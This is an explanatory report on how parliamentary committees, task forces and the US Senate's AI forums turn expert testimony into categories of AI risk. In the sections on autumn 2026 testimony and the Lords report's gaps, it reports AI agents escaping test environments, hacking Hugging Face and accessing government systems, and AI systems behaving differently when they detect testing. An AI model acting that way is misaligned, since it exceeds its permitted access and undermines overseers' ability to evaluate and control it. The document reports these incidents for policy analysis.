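# How Government and Policy Reports Turn Expert Testimony into Categories of AI Risk

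## How evidence on AI risk reaches an official report

An official report on AI risk sets out the dangers a public body believes artificial intelligence poses, and usually what it wants a government to do about them. The body's members are rarely AI specialists, so they learn the subject from people who know it, such as researchers, company staff, campaigners and regulators. What these people tell the body is called testimony. It can run to hundreds of pages, which the report reduces to a list of conclusions under a handful of headings. Synthesis is the whole process of turning testimony into those conclusions, and the category scheme is the final set of headings under which the body groups the risks.

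Bodies that write official reports have no agreed scheme for categorising AI risks. *AI safety*, a UK House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), noted continuing disagreement over what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Each body therefore creates its own headings or borrows someone else's, and a reader who sees only the finished report can easily assume that the risks naturally divide that way.

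### Four kinds of body

A legislative committee is a group of legislators who investigate a subject and report to their own chamber. In the UK these are select committees, made up of members from several parties. One of them, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, has up to six members from each House of Parliament. For its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it examined whether existing law protects human rights against AI. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings before publishing the report in September.

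A task force or study committee is a temporary group with one subject, and it usually has more freedom in how it hears from people. The US Senate's AI Insight Forums of 2023 are a loose example, since four senators ran them outside the ordinary committee system. According to Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023), majority leader Chuck Schumer thought traditional committee hearings were insufficient for AI and announced a list of topics for discussion instead. Nine private sessions followed, and the four senators published a roadmap for AI policy in May 2024.

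Governments can also appoint a scientific panel whose members review published research and write the report themselves, as the experts behind the International AI Safety Report do. In that case, the same people supply the expertise and condense it.

Lastly, an agency can run a public consultation, in which it publishes questions, anyone may answer by a deadline, and officials write up the replies. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration did this in 2023, when it asked for comments on how to hold AI systems accountable. A consultation doesn't require a hearing, so respondents may never have to answer questions about their submissions.

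### Written evidence, oral evidence and private briefings

UK select committees are the easiest of these bodies to follow step by step because they publish their procedure in some detail. The House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022) defines evidence as information that a committee formally receives for an inquiry. Written evidence is a submission that answers the committee's questions, and any member of the public can send one. Oral evidence comes only from invited witnesses, whom members question at a hearing, usually in public and on camera.

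Under the rules of the US House of Representatives, committees must get a written statement from each witness in advance, as far as practicable, and keep the spoken opening to a short summary of it. UK parliamentary committees, by contrast, generally prefer to start with questions, and they don't allow slides.

A private briefing is a conversation with members or their staff that is not part of the published evidence. *Select committees currently accepting written evidence* (2024), a notice to academics from Research and Innovation Portsmouth, listed private briefings alongside written and oral evidence as ways to contribute to one inquiry into social care. A private briefing differs from confidential evidence, which a committee formally accepts and reads but does not publish. The distinction matters legally because UK Parliament guidance limits protection from legal action to formal proceedings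 and formal evidence. Readers also cannot trace an idea that a staff member picked up in a briefing the way they can trace a quotation to a transcript.

Terms of reference are the official statement of what an inquiry may examine. The House defines the committee's broader remit in the order that appoints it. According to Erskine May's *Orders of reference* (2019), part of the standard manual of parliamentary procedure, the committee itself interprets that order. Members can therefore choose an inquiry's scope, within wide limits. In 1906, for example, a committee on postal workers voted on whether a subject fell within its terms. When members consulted the Speaker, he held that the chair had been right to let the committee decide.

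### The steps of an inquiry

A committee first chooses a subject. Lincoln Policy Hub's *Engaging with Parliament* (2021) explains to researchers that the committee often then hears a few experts in private before issuing its terms of reference and its call for evidence, the public invitation to write in. The Joint Committee on Human Rights held its early session in public. Its *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025) records the session on 2 July 2025, when the witnesses included David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute, and Ravi Naik, a lawyer. They spoke more than three weeks before others could respond to the call for evidence, which was open from 25 July to 5 September according to the ICO's *UK Parliament’s Joint Committee on Human Rights call for evidence* (2025), a notice from the UK data protection regulator.

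Outside specialists can also help write those questions. Research and Innovation Portsmouth's *Select committees currently accepting written evidence* (2025) lists advice on drafting the call for evidence among the duties of a specialist adviser that a House of Lords finance sub-committee advertised for. Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics at Birmingham, was a specialist adviser to the human rights committee.

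People then send in their submissions, which Commons guidance asks them to limit to what is relevant to the terms of reference. A committee may refuse a submission or accept it without publishing it. Staff gather and analyse the material, which helps the committee decide whom to call as witnesses. The committee may want to hear more from the writer of an interesting submission, or may look for a witness to fill a gap. Privacy International, a campaigning organisation, recounts in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that it sent in a written submission and was then invited to give oral evidence.

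Before each hearing, committee staff write a background paper for members, which sometimes contains suggested questions, according to the UK Parliament's *Witnesses and oral evidence*. They also tell witnesses informally what to expect. A session usually lasts up to two hours, and the limited time affects what goes on the record. The Commons encourages witnesses who have nothing to add to an earlier answer to say so and let the committee move on. At the opening hearing of a Lords inquiry into large language models, the systems behind chatbots, the chair told four witnesses that if everybody answered every question "we will be here for ever" (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). This is a sensible way to run a hearing, but it means a transcript can't show how many witnesses agreed with an answer, because those who stayed silent may have agreed, partly agreed,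 or not had the chance to speak.

Once the hearings end, the members usually meet to discuss a proposed structure and an outline of the narrative and recommendations before the chair commissions a draft. The UK Parliament's *Select committee reports*, a page in the procedural guide for MPs, calls these meetings "heads of report" discussions and describes them as often vital to the staff who write the report. Members then receive the draft, propose amendments and agree the text in private.

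Most Westminster committee reports pass without a vote. If members cannot agree, the chair can take them through the draft paragraph by paragraph, and the votes appear in the formal minutes published with the report. A member may also propose a complete alternative draft, although the UK Parliament's *Considering and amending reports* says this is rare and that such a draft is not formally a minority report. Dissent is easier in the US House of Representatives, where members may attach minority or dissenting views to a committee's report. At Westminster, members may settle a disagreement by softening a sentence and then agree the report unanimously, in which case the minutes will not record the disagreement.

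The government should reply to a committee's report within two months of publication, but this deadline has little force. The committee also cannot compel anyone to act on its recommendations. Privacy International wrote that the deadline for the human rights report had passed "with no commitments".

Committees usually follow these steps, but they can skip the call for evidence, begin with a hearing, or end an inquiry with a letter instead of a report.

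### Where the headings come from

Much of a category scheme can be in place before the first submission arrives. Computer Weekly reported that when the Joint Committee on Human Rights began its inquiry, its particular focus was on privacy and data usage, discrimination and bias, and effective remedies for people whose rights AI had violated. Fourteen months later, the committee's report set out the "key risks" under equality and non-discrimination, privacy and data protection, the right to an effective remedy, and "other rights". Apart from the last, a catch-all, these headings had hardly changed from the original focus, and the witnesses supplied the material under them.

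The same launch documents excluded social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms from the inquiry's scope, as the law firm Wiggin noted at the time. An expert who considered misinformation the gravest threat to rights had, in effect, been told to raise it elsewhere. If misinformation gets little space in the final report, that doesn't show how much it worried the people who testified.

When Greg Clark, the chair, opened a Commons inquiry into the governance of AI in January 2023, he said he had asked ChatGPT for three questions such an inquiry might pursue. The Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records that the answers covered ethical and transparent use, harm to employment and the economy, and the balance between innovation and protection. Clark found the resemblance to the committee's own questions uncanny, and his clerks thought it highly likely that ChatGPT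 had seen the inquiry's terms of reference. They were probably wrong, because ChatGPT could not search the web then and its training text largely stopped in 2021, before the inquiry existed. More likely, these categories were already in common use, and both the committee's questions and ChatGPT's answers reflected them.

The period an inquiry considers can also shape the headings in its report. The Lords inquiry into language models focused on the next three years. When a member asked about risks within that period, Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, named mass disinformation, effects on the labour market and large-scale cyberattacks. Because the question covered only those three years, it would be a mistake to read her answer as a ranking of all the dangers of AI.

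Headings can also arise during drafting, at heads-of-report meetings. Testimony has the best chance of changing the report's structure at this stage, because members have the evidence by then. This stage is also the hardest to study, because the meetings are private and rejected structures are not published.

A body can also borrow its categories from an existing framework. The human rights committee's headings are categories of rights law, and its chapter on risks opens with the Council of Europe's framework convention, a treaty on AI and human rights. Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* summarises an inquiry that drew 84 written submissions and looked at risks to consumers and risks to financial stability. Those two headings match the existing duties of the UK's financial regulators. Borrowed categories are practical because readers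 in government already know what the words mean and who is responsible. But a harm that nobody considered when the framework was written may not fit any of its categories.

### What a risk category does

A risk category is a heading together with a rule, often unstated, for what belongs under it. For example, the human rights committee heard about the use of AI to make fake sexualised images of women and girls. In a scheme based on rights, this harm can go under privacy or equality. In a scheme based on causes, it would go under misuse, meaning harm that a person intentionally uses AI to cause. The choice of scheme may affect whether the remedy that comes to mind is a right to redress, as in the first scheme, or a criminal offence, as in the second.

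Reports need a few such headings for practical reasons. For example, each chapter needs a subject, and a report based on seventy submissions cannot give each submission its own chapter.

Headings also make it possible to compare risks. The human rights committee wants the government to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and regulate others according to risk. Anyone applying such a rule must first group the uses and judge some groups worse than others. This comparison is unmanageable with forty separate harms and too crude to guide anyone with only two.

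Committees address their recommendations to a department, the wider government, or an agency or regulator, so a risk category is easier to act on when it matches the responsibilities of one of these bodies. AI does not fit well into such categories. According to Erskine May, committees regularly find that policy questions cross departmental boundaries, and the human rights committee gave its own cross-cutting remit as a reason for examining a technology that affects so many fields. Some bodies sort by the missing remedy instead. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, for example, arranges its main chapter by ten gaps in safeguards.

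### Assertion, finding and recommendation

An assertion is what a witness told the body writing the report, a finding is what that body concluded, and a recommendation is what it thinks somebody should do. Reports switch between the three quickly, sometimes within a paragraph, and readers who quote them often lose track of which is which.

The January 2023 hearing provides a clear example of an assertion. Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, told MPs that one could reasonably expect economic disruption in the not-too-distant future, with much churn in labour markets. A few minutes later Stephen Metcalfe, a member of the committee, said he had worried about AI replacing workers since 2016 but had not really seen any impact. Osborne may well have been right, but at that point the committee had only a witness's forecast and a member's doubt. To make a finding, the members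 would have to agree on a statement about the subject. A recommendation would take a further step, because people who accept that jobs will go can still disagree about retraining, taxes or whether to act at all.

The summary of the human rights report is harder to separate into assertions, findings and recommendations. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote that it "heard clear evidence" of novel and serious risks to human rights. "Heard" signals an assertion by witnesses, but "clear" is the committee's own judgment, so the sentence works as a finding. The statement that the legal landscape is "patchy and confused" is a finding attributed to no witness, and the call for a dedicated AI Bill is a recommendation. The summary closes by quoting an unnamed witness: "The only growth worth having is one that protects human rights." This is another assertion, but it concerns values, so evidence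 could not confirm it. Placed directly after the recommendations, the quotation lends them support without the committee having to adopt it.

The back pages of a Commons report list the witnesses and published submissions, with links, and footnotes in the text cite the transcript behind each quotation. These help readers distinguish the evidence from the committee's conclusions. The House of Commons warns that a name on these lists does not signal agreement with the report, whose conclusions are "solely those of the Committee". Anyone who cites such a report as the view of experts is therefore citing a group of politicians' interpretation of the experts' evidence.

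## Who is heard, and who counts as an expert

Legislative committees, unlike courts, have no test of a witness's qualifications for giving expert opinion, so in practice an expert is anyone a committee invites to inform it. Committees examining AI have invited university researchers, company executives, election officials, campaigners and people who have resigned from AI companies. These people know very different things, and a reader can't tell from the phrase "experts told us" which of them was speaking.

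### How committees choose witnesses

Marc Geddes, a political scientist, spent 14 weeks observing the office that runs House of Commons committees and drew on 43 interviews with members, chairs and staff. *Committee Hearings of the UK Parliament* (Geddes, 2018) gives four reasons why committees choose the witnesses they do, and only the last has much to do with what the witness knows. Members want political balance, so that each party hears from someone whose views it likes. Hearings have to run smoothly, which favours people who are confident at Westminster. Inquiries often start at short notice, which favours people who live near London. And sometimes the committee has no choice, because the inquiry concerns a particular minister or firm.

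People invited to testify have a large advantage over those who only send in a submission, because written evidence may never reach the members directly. Several of Geddes's interviewees admitted that they had no time to read it and left it to staff.

In *Who Gives Evidence to Parliamentary Committees?*, Pedersen, Halpin and Rasmussen compared parliamentary committees in the UK, Denmark and the Netherlands and found that the rules for calling witnesses and the committees' agendas both influenced which interests were heard.

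Geddes also counted every witness before 24 Commons committees in 2013–14, on all subjects. Of the 3,225 witnesses, 36.8% came from the civil service and public bodies, 10.7% from private companies and 8.1% from higher education. Business and trade associations, which he classes as non-profits, made up another 6.4%. Only 13 witnesses appeared as members of the public or users of a service. These figures predate the AI inquiries but give a rough baseline.

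### Who has testified on AI

The available counts for AI in the US show a larger share for industry. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach 2026) studies six hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and its appendix lists 21 witnesses. Eight came purely from the technology industry, and five more combined industry work with research or had left the industry. The media executives on the list could speak as injured parties, since AI companies train their systems on news articles, but no witness came from a trade union or a community group.

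The exact share from industry is uncertain. Leach writes that ten of sixteen participants came from industry, which doesn't match her own list. The count also depends heavily on how one classifies people such as Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor whom she codes as both academia and industry. A fair reading is that industry accounts for between 8 and 13 of the 21.

New Jersey's AI task force had a similar imbalance. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), a study of 18 US state reports, counted 35 outside participants in the task force: 19 from industry, 11 from academia and 3 from civic groups. The breakdown leaves two participants unaccounted for. One of the three civic participants was affiliated with a governmental organisation. The imbalance is awkward because the task force's own report said the state should prioritise underserved communities. However, a head count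 doesn't show how long each person spoke or whether anyone believed them.

"Industry" can also include businesses with different interests. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 submissions to an EU consultation, of which 39.8% came from business, 21.6% from non-governmental organisations and 16.8% from academics. Only about a quarter of the businesses were technology companies. A business in another sector, such as a manufacturer that buys AI, may want stricter duties on the company that sells it.

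### What each kind of witness can support

Witnesses can offer three kinds of knowledge. Technical knowledge concerns how AI systems work and what tests of them show. Knowledge of conduct concerns what a particular company did, such as who approved a release and which checks staff skipped. Experience of harm is what people know because AI affected their work, money or safety. A witness may have more than one of these, but being credible on one doesn't make them credible on the others.

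Academic researchers are usually strongest on technical questions, though committees often invite them to go beyond these. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told senators in 2023 that he had estimated the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. His field qualifies him to explain why such a system might be hard to control, but the figure is an economic forecast, and Leach notes that Russell didn't explain the evidence for it at the hearing.

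Officials know what existing law lets them do and what complaints they receive. David Scanlan, New Hampshire's secretary of state, was the only government witness on Leach's list. Unlike a company that detects fake audio, he could describe how a state handles it in an election.

People who have suffered harm know its effects best, but they often can't establish its cause. An appendix to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a comment to a US agency from an animation artist, who wrote that AI companies had taken artists' work without consent and were now competing for their clients. An artist knows firsthand when clients leave, but only the company may be able to confirm whether a particular system was trained on a particular drawing.

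This kind of testimony is also easy to filter out. The comment was part of a letter-writing campaign, and Tran and colleagues excluded near-duplicates from their analysis, along with 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. These exclusions were reasonable for a study of citations, but they probably removed much of the testimony about personal harm. The trend in Parliament may be the opposite. The University of Edinburgh reports that a later study by Geddes found that committees increasingly emphasized lived experience, while the volume of evidence strained their staff.

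Whether company staff can speak about both technology and conduct depends on whom the company sends. For New York City Council's hearing in October 2026, Anthropic chose the head of its Frontier Red Team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities. According to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Meta all chose people from their policy departments. A policy director can explain a company's position well but may not know what an engineer saw in a test.

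### The insiders of autumn 2026

Former employees are valuable witnesses because they know how the company behaved and no longer need its permission to describe it, but their knowledge goes out of date.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting at OpenAI and left in 2024, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to automate AI research, and guessed there was about a 50% chance of this happening by the end of 2028. He also argued that AI systems increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test will soon be almost no evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

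Kokotajlo's most concrete claim concerned an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. He said there had been several such incidents, and that OpenAI had let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate only one of them, giving it six days on site. He asked for more transparency and for companies to use less of their computing power for AI research.

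The senators had reason to treat these statements differently. The 50% figure is Kokotajlo's personal forecast rather than a measurement, even though he worked at OpenAI. Other researchers can examine his argument about testing without trusting him. His claim about METR concerns a matter of fact, but he had left OpenAI about two years before the incident and did not witness it. The subcommittee could ask METR and OpenAI, which had first-hand knowledge of it.

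Five days later he appeared before the New York City Council with Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Coxon came voluntarily and that the council had subpoenaed the other two, which it rarely does.

Coxon said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore". He also thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI, which could end in extinction. He had been in a position to see the coding habits weeks earlier, but his forecast was a judgement about the whole future of a technology, on which well-informed people disagree widely. Turner, for instance, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. Gioino's headline and Stan's (2026), *‘More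 likely than not that humanity loses control’*, both led with Coxon's forecast, although the council could have checked the remark about code far more easily.

Turner's main evidence was about conduct. He said he had sent Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures to try to change a deal between Google and the Pentagon. Hassabis passed the pages to two senior policy executives, who Turner said had not finished evaluating them when Google signed. Turner can vouch for what he sent, but the two executives would have to explain why the evaluation stalled.

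The companies' witnesses responded that their systems were already improving people's daily lives and that they were "laser-focused" on safety (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). They could not say how large the worst-case risk was. McDonough (2026) covered the hearing for the local political press under the headline *Leading AI companies fail to impress at City Council AI hearing*. The witnesses' failure to give a number is weak evidence either way, because nobody has a reliable method for calculating the chance of losing control of AI. A confident figure from a company would have deserved as much suspicion as one from a critic. A stated commitment to safety is little evidence of whether engineers check the code.

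These seven people were also a small part of the hearing. *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, from BetaNYC, a civic technology group whose director testified, lists 106 speakers in just over ten hours.

### Has industry captured the evidence?

The worry about company witnesses is usually called regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define it as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers, so influence alone does not count as capture.

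*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers know they lack knowledge about AI, that they turn to those who have it, and that the dominant technology companies who supply it have a stake in the result. The argument does not require anyone to be corrupt. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same point about regulators, who find it hard not to defer to the firms they regulate, and uses it to argue against having a central AI regulator at all. The argument's three premises are not equally strong.

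**Firms have the best information about their own systems and accidents.** If Kokotajlo is right, even METR, a specialist evaluator, saw only what OpenAI allowed. But firms' advantage shrinks as the effects get further from the laboratory. An AI developer has no special knowledge of what happens to wages, or to tenants whom landlords screen by algorithm.

Tran and colleagues tested a related idea, that companies overwhelm officials with technical material. They used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal requests and proposed rules concerning AI. In comments of equal length, civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as companies did, universities 2.4 times as many, and trade associations, which often speak for companies, 1.7 times as many. Companies evidently did not provide more documented evidence than these groups. But citation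 counts don't measure the knowledge companies keep to themselves, which matters most for this premise.

Firms have an interest in how a report describes risk. A company may play down a danger to avoid regulation, or play it up to win licensing rules that smaller rivals can't afford to comply with. Most of the 17 policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 were worried about weak rules or none. In September 2026, however, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said AI development needed to slow down, which is hard to describe as playing down the risk. Kokotajlo sensibly suggested that if they meant it, progress towards automated AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI should visibly slow.

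Critics of the companies also have interests. An interest is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the "Baptists" in an old theory of regulation, who campaigned on moral grounds to ban Sunday alcohol sales while bootleggers profited from the ban. Kokotajlo runs a non-profit focused on the future of AI, and R Street is itself committed to light regulation. Tran and colleagues found that 38 commenters accounted for 55% of all citations to a commenter's own organisation. Of those 38, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were companies.

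**The evidence that committees rely on what firms tell them is mixed.** PSA Parliaments (2018), a group of academics who study legislatures, published the complaint that Commons committees lack the staff and expertise to judge rival claims by anything more than vague plausibility. Leach gives an example of what can follow. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At a later hearing the subcommittee's chair listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without Altman's qualification, though he may have picked the idea up elsewhere.

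Agencies can pay attention to a comment without agreeing with it. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 US federal rules on all subjects, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed nearly three years ago did not think that industry had captured US AI policy, although many disliked how much influence it had. Newer research, described in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, found 27 patterns of corporate capture in news articles, but news coverage is better at showing what companies attempted than whether it worked.

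The capture argument is therefore strongest where a committee asks about a company's own systems and has no other source, and much weaker where it asks about discrimination or jobs. Testimony may also be the wrong place to look for capture, because a company that helps decide which questions an inquiry asks has less need to supply the answers. Interviewees identified agenda-setting as a channel of influence in 15 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, more than any other channel.

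Excluding companies would be a poor remedy. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation inevitable, and desirable because it gives officials technical knowledge and shows them what firms are doing. Kokotajlo told the council that OpenAI took days to discover what its agents had done to Hugging Face. Only OpenAI can explain the delay, and officials can't question it unless they invite it.

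### Safeguards

Committees can at least require experts to disclose their interests. US House rules require witnesses from outside government to disclose related federal grants and contracts, and specialist advisers to Commons committees declare their interests on appointment. Members can also ask these advisers whether a witness's answer was any good. But the advisers work part-time, and in such a small field, people who understand frontier AI have often worked for AI companies or taken their money. Industry's influence over academics came up as a concern in ten of the interviews by Wei and colleagues, who recommend independent funding and more technical expertise inside government.

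Another approach is to let companies comment on a report but not write it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI among its industry reviewers, and lists civil society reviewers separately. These labels need some care, because the civil society list includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry.

Subpoenas help with reluctant witnesses but don't guarantee attendance. SpaceXAI responded to New York's subpoena but was still not expected to send anyone, according to Chen. The council's speaker also invited current and former employees to come forward confidentially. Confidentiality protects people who would otherwise stay silent, but it also means outsiders can't check their evidence.

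Disclosure is also limited because people's roles change. In July 2026, Matt Clifford was chair of ARIA, a UK public research funder, and a former AI adviser to the prime minister. By early September, he had also accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic.

He intended to keep the ARIA post. The select committee chair, Chi Onwurah, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She asked how commercially valuable information was protected, and whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage by having the person step out of particular decisions.

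## How committees turn hearings into findings

Most committees turn testimony into findings by narrative synthesis. Staff and members read the evidence, select what seems important, group it by subject and explain in prose what they think it shows. They have no fixed rule for how much weight to give each piece.

Committees have no fixed rule for combining testimony like the one medical researchers often use to combine several trials of a drug. In a meta-analysis, researchers multiply each trial's result by a weight, commonly one divided by its variance, so that precise trials count for more. They then add up the weighted results and divide by the sum of the weights. Anyone who applies the same rule to the same data gets the same answer. Testimony can't be combined this way, because a professor's warning has no variance and can't be averaged with a company's promise. Two careful committees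 could read the same transcripts and reach different findings, and no calculation would show which was right.

Narrative synthesis suits expert testimony better than a formula would, because one witness with a good argument should outweigh ten with a bad one. But readers have to trust much of the committee's weighing.

### Who does the weighing

To produce *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard 41 expert witnesses, reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence, met small businesses and visited Google. Its staff for the inquiry were a clerk, a policy analyst and an operations officer, and Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, was its specialist adviser.

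In *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, Kamall (2024), one of the committee's thirteen members, thanked the staff for their work "in writing the report". Staff normally draft committee reports at Westminster, so an official was probably the first person to decide whether a submission mattered. Members who disagreed could change the draft, but only if they knew what the official had left out.

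Committees show how they weighed testimony mostly through short phrases. For instance, the Lords committee "heard widespread concern" that people could easily customise openly available models, which might then spread out of control. The footnote cites one witness, three written submissions and a magazine article. Neither "widespread" nor phrases such as "the majority of our evidence" has a defined threshold, so a reader can't tell whether only these five sources raised the concern or the staff chose them as the best examples from many.

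### Following one finding through the Lords report

One of the committee's findings is easy to follow from evidence to recommendation. It begins in paragraph 113, where the committee lists five ways in which language models could cause harm:

- people deploy a model inappropriately, for example to diagnose patients without proper safeguards
- malicious people gain new tools
- a model performs poorly or malfunctions
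- people gradually come to rely on models too much
- humans lose control of a highly capable system

The committee could have used these as headings, but it arranged the chapter mainly by how soon a harm might arrive and how bad it might be. It borrowed the severity scale from the government's National Risk Register and put social harms such as discrimination at the end.

In paragraph 114, the committee wrote that its evidence "was clear" that language models would at first act as a "force multiplier" for malicious activity and would not introduce qualitatively new risks. It expected the most immediate security risks over the next three years to have minor to moderate effects.

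The footnote to the force-multiplier claim cites nine sources. Three are witnesses: Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at Cohere, which develops language models; Chris Anley, chief scientist at the cyber security firm NCC Group; and Lyric Jain, chief executive of Logically, a firm that counters disinformation. Five are written submissions, from three regulators, the Open Data Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The last is a government assessment of the risks of generative AI.

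The next eleven paragraphs apply the claim to cyber attacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse images and disinformation. Anley's evidence fits it closely. He said that language models currently made attackers more efficient and lowered the barriers to entry, but were not a game-changing leap in capability. Jain estimated that the Russian disinformation campaign aimed at the 2016 US election had cost at least $10 million, but that private individuals could now generate comparable material for $1,000. The paragraphs on terrorism cite published work by Europol and others but no witnesses or submissions, so "our evidence" evidently included material the staff had found themselves.

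In paragraph 128, the committee adopts the claim as a conclusion, saying that the most immediate security concerns come from "making existing malicious activities easier, rather than qualitatively new risks". In the next sentence, it recommends that the government work with industry to scale up existing protections in the four areas, focusing particularly on disinformation before the coming elections.

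The committee changed the wording slightly. It dropped "Our evidence was clear" and made the statement in its own voice. It also dropped the three-year period, leaving only the word "immediate". These changes matter because the recommendation depends on the claim. If AI only makes old crimes easier, more of the old defences is a sensible response, but it might not be enough against a new kind of threat.

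The testimony supports the emphasis on disinformation. Four witnesses raised the issue, including Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, who said she was "extremely worried". But the general election due by January 2025 may have influenced the emphasis as much as the testimony did.

### What the footnotes show

A "Q" number in a footnote refers to a numbered question in the oral evidence. The transcripts are public, so a reader can look up question 24 and see whether Anley was talking about malicious uses in general or only about hacking. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023), the transcript of the first session, covers questions 1 to 11 and names the witnesses and the members present.

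The committee had warned that organisations might have reasons to emphasise or downplay risk. Anley and Jain worked for firms that sell protection against some of these threats, and Blunsom's employer sells language models. These interests probably favour different accounts of the risk, which makes the agreement between the three sources somewhat more convincing.

The government assessment supports the committee's forecast less than it appears to, because the forecast ran to about the start of 2027 and the assessment is titled *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*.

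But the footnotes list only the testimony that supports a claim. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, also answered question 24, and called existing methods of securing the models "ineffective". The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported his answer 24 paragraphs later, under catastrophic risk. The footnote on the force-multiplier claim doesn't cite him. He may have disagreed with the claim or been making a different point, and a reader would need the transcript to find out. The footnote also doesn't show how many of the 41 witnesses discussed the subject. Support from three witnesses would be strong if only four had discussed it, and much weaker if all 41 had.

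The step from conclusion to recommendation has the least support. The committee cited NCC Group's submission and a letter from the AI minister for the problem of scale and speed, which is that attackers move first while defences take time to upgrade. The recommendation is reasonable, but it is the committee's own judgement, and it cited nobody for the view that scaling up existing protections would solve the problem. When the committee asked whether the government was expanding those protections, the government declined to give details.

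Later events have exposed a gap in this part of the report. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. These incidents don't contradict paragraph 114, which concerned people with bad intentions. They fit better under malfunction and loss of control, which the Lords had listed one paragraph earlier but left out of the near-term security risks. The Lords called that list non-exhaustive, but an official who planned from its four areas would not have prepared for an AI agent escaping from a test.

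### The Senate's forums and roadmap

Outsiders have much less to check from the US Senate's AI Insight Forums, nine private sessions held between September and December 2023. Senators Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young heard from more than 150 people. The senators put participants' written statements online, but these show only what people had prepared, not anything they conceded when someone disagreed.

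The list of topics that Schumer had announced in June 2023, about three months before the first forum, included innovation, the workforce, national security, copyright, privacy and liability, and "guarding against doomsday scenarios". The first forum was a general one, and each of the other eight had a theme. The roadmap of May 2024 has eight policy headings:

1. Supporting US innovation in AI
2. AI and the workforce
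3. High-impact uses of AI
4. Elections and democracy
5. Privacy and liability
6. Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright
7. Safeguarding against AI risks
8. National security

These are the themes of the eight forums, in the order they took place. The categories therefore came before the testimony, at least in outline. This is understandable, because anyone who invites 150 people to nine meetings has to decide what each meeting is about. The organisers kept this grouping afterwards, though they could have changed it if the discussions had pointed to a better one.

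The senators renamed some of the categories. The "doomsday scenarios" of June 2023 became "AI risks" in the roadmap, a broader and calmer heading. The published record doesn't show why. Participants may have persuaded the senators that the first name was too dramatic, or the senators may have wanted words that both parties could agree to.

At least one of the roadmap's main numbers also predates the forums. The senators backed spending at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence, a figure they took from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that finished its work in 2021.

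At the first forum, Schumer asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI, and he reported that everyone in the room raised a hand, including Elon Musk and the president of the country's largest trade union federation. This was an unusually explicit method of synthesis because a show of hands records how many people agreed, which most committee reports never do. However, the question was so broad that people who wanted completely different laws could all say yes.

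Critics objected to both the process and the result. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, complained that technology executives were briefing senators behind closed doors. After the roadmap appeared, a coalition of civil society groups that included the AI Now Institute and Accountable Tech responded with a "shadow report", *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*. The coalition argued that industry had too much influence on the forums, and that the roadmap offered AI developers public money while proposing few enforceable rules. It also argued that the Senate already had enough evidence of present harms, such as discrimination, to act without more meetings.

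The complaint about rules is largely right. The roadmap mostly encourages Senate committees to consider legislation and leaves its content to them. The complaint about influence is harder to establish, because unions and civil rights groups also attended the forums, and the $32 billion figure came from a body that had reported two years before they began. A shadow report is also a narrative synthesis, written by people who chose their own evidence.

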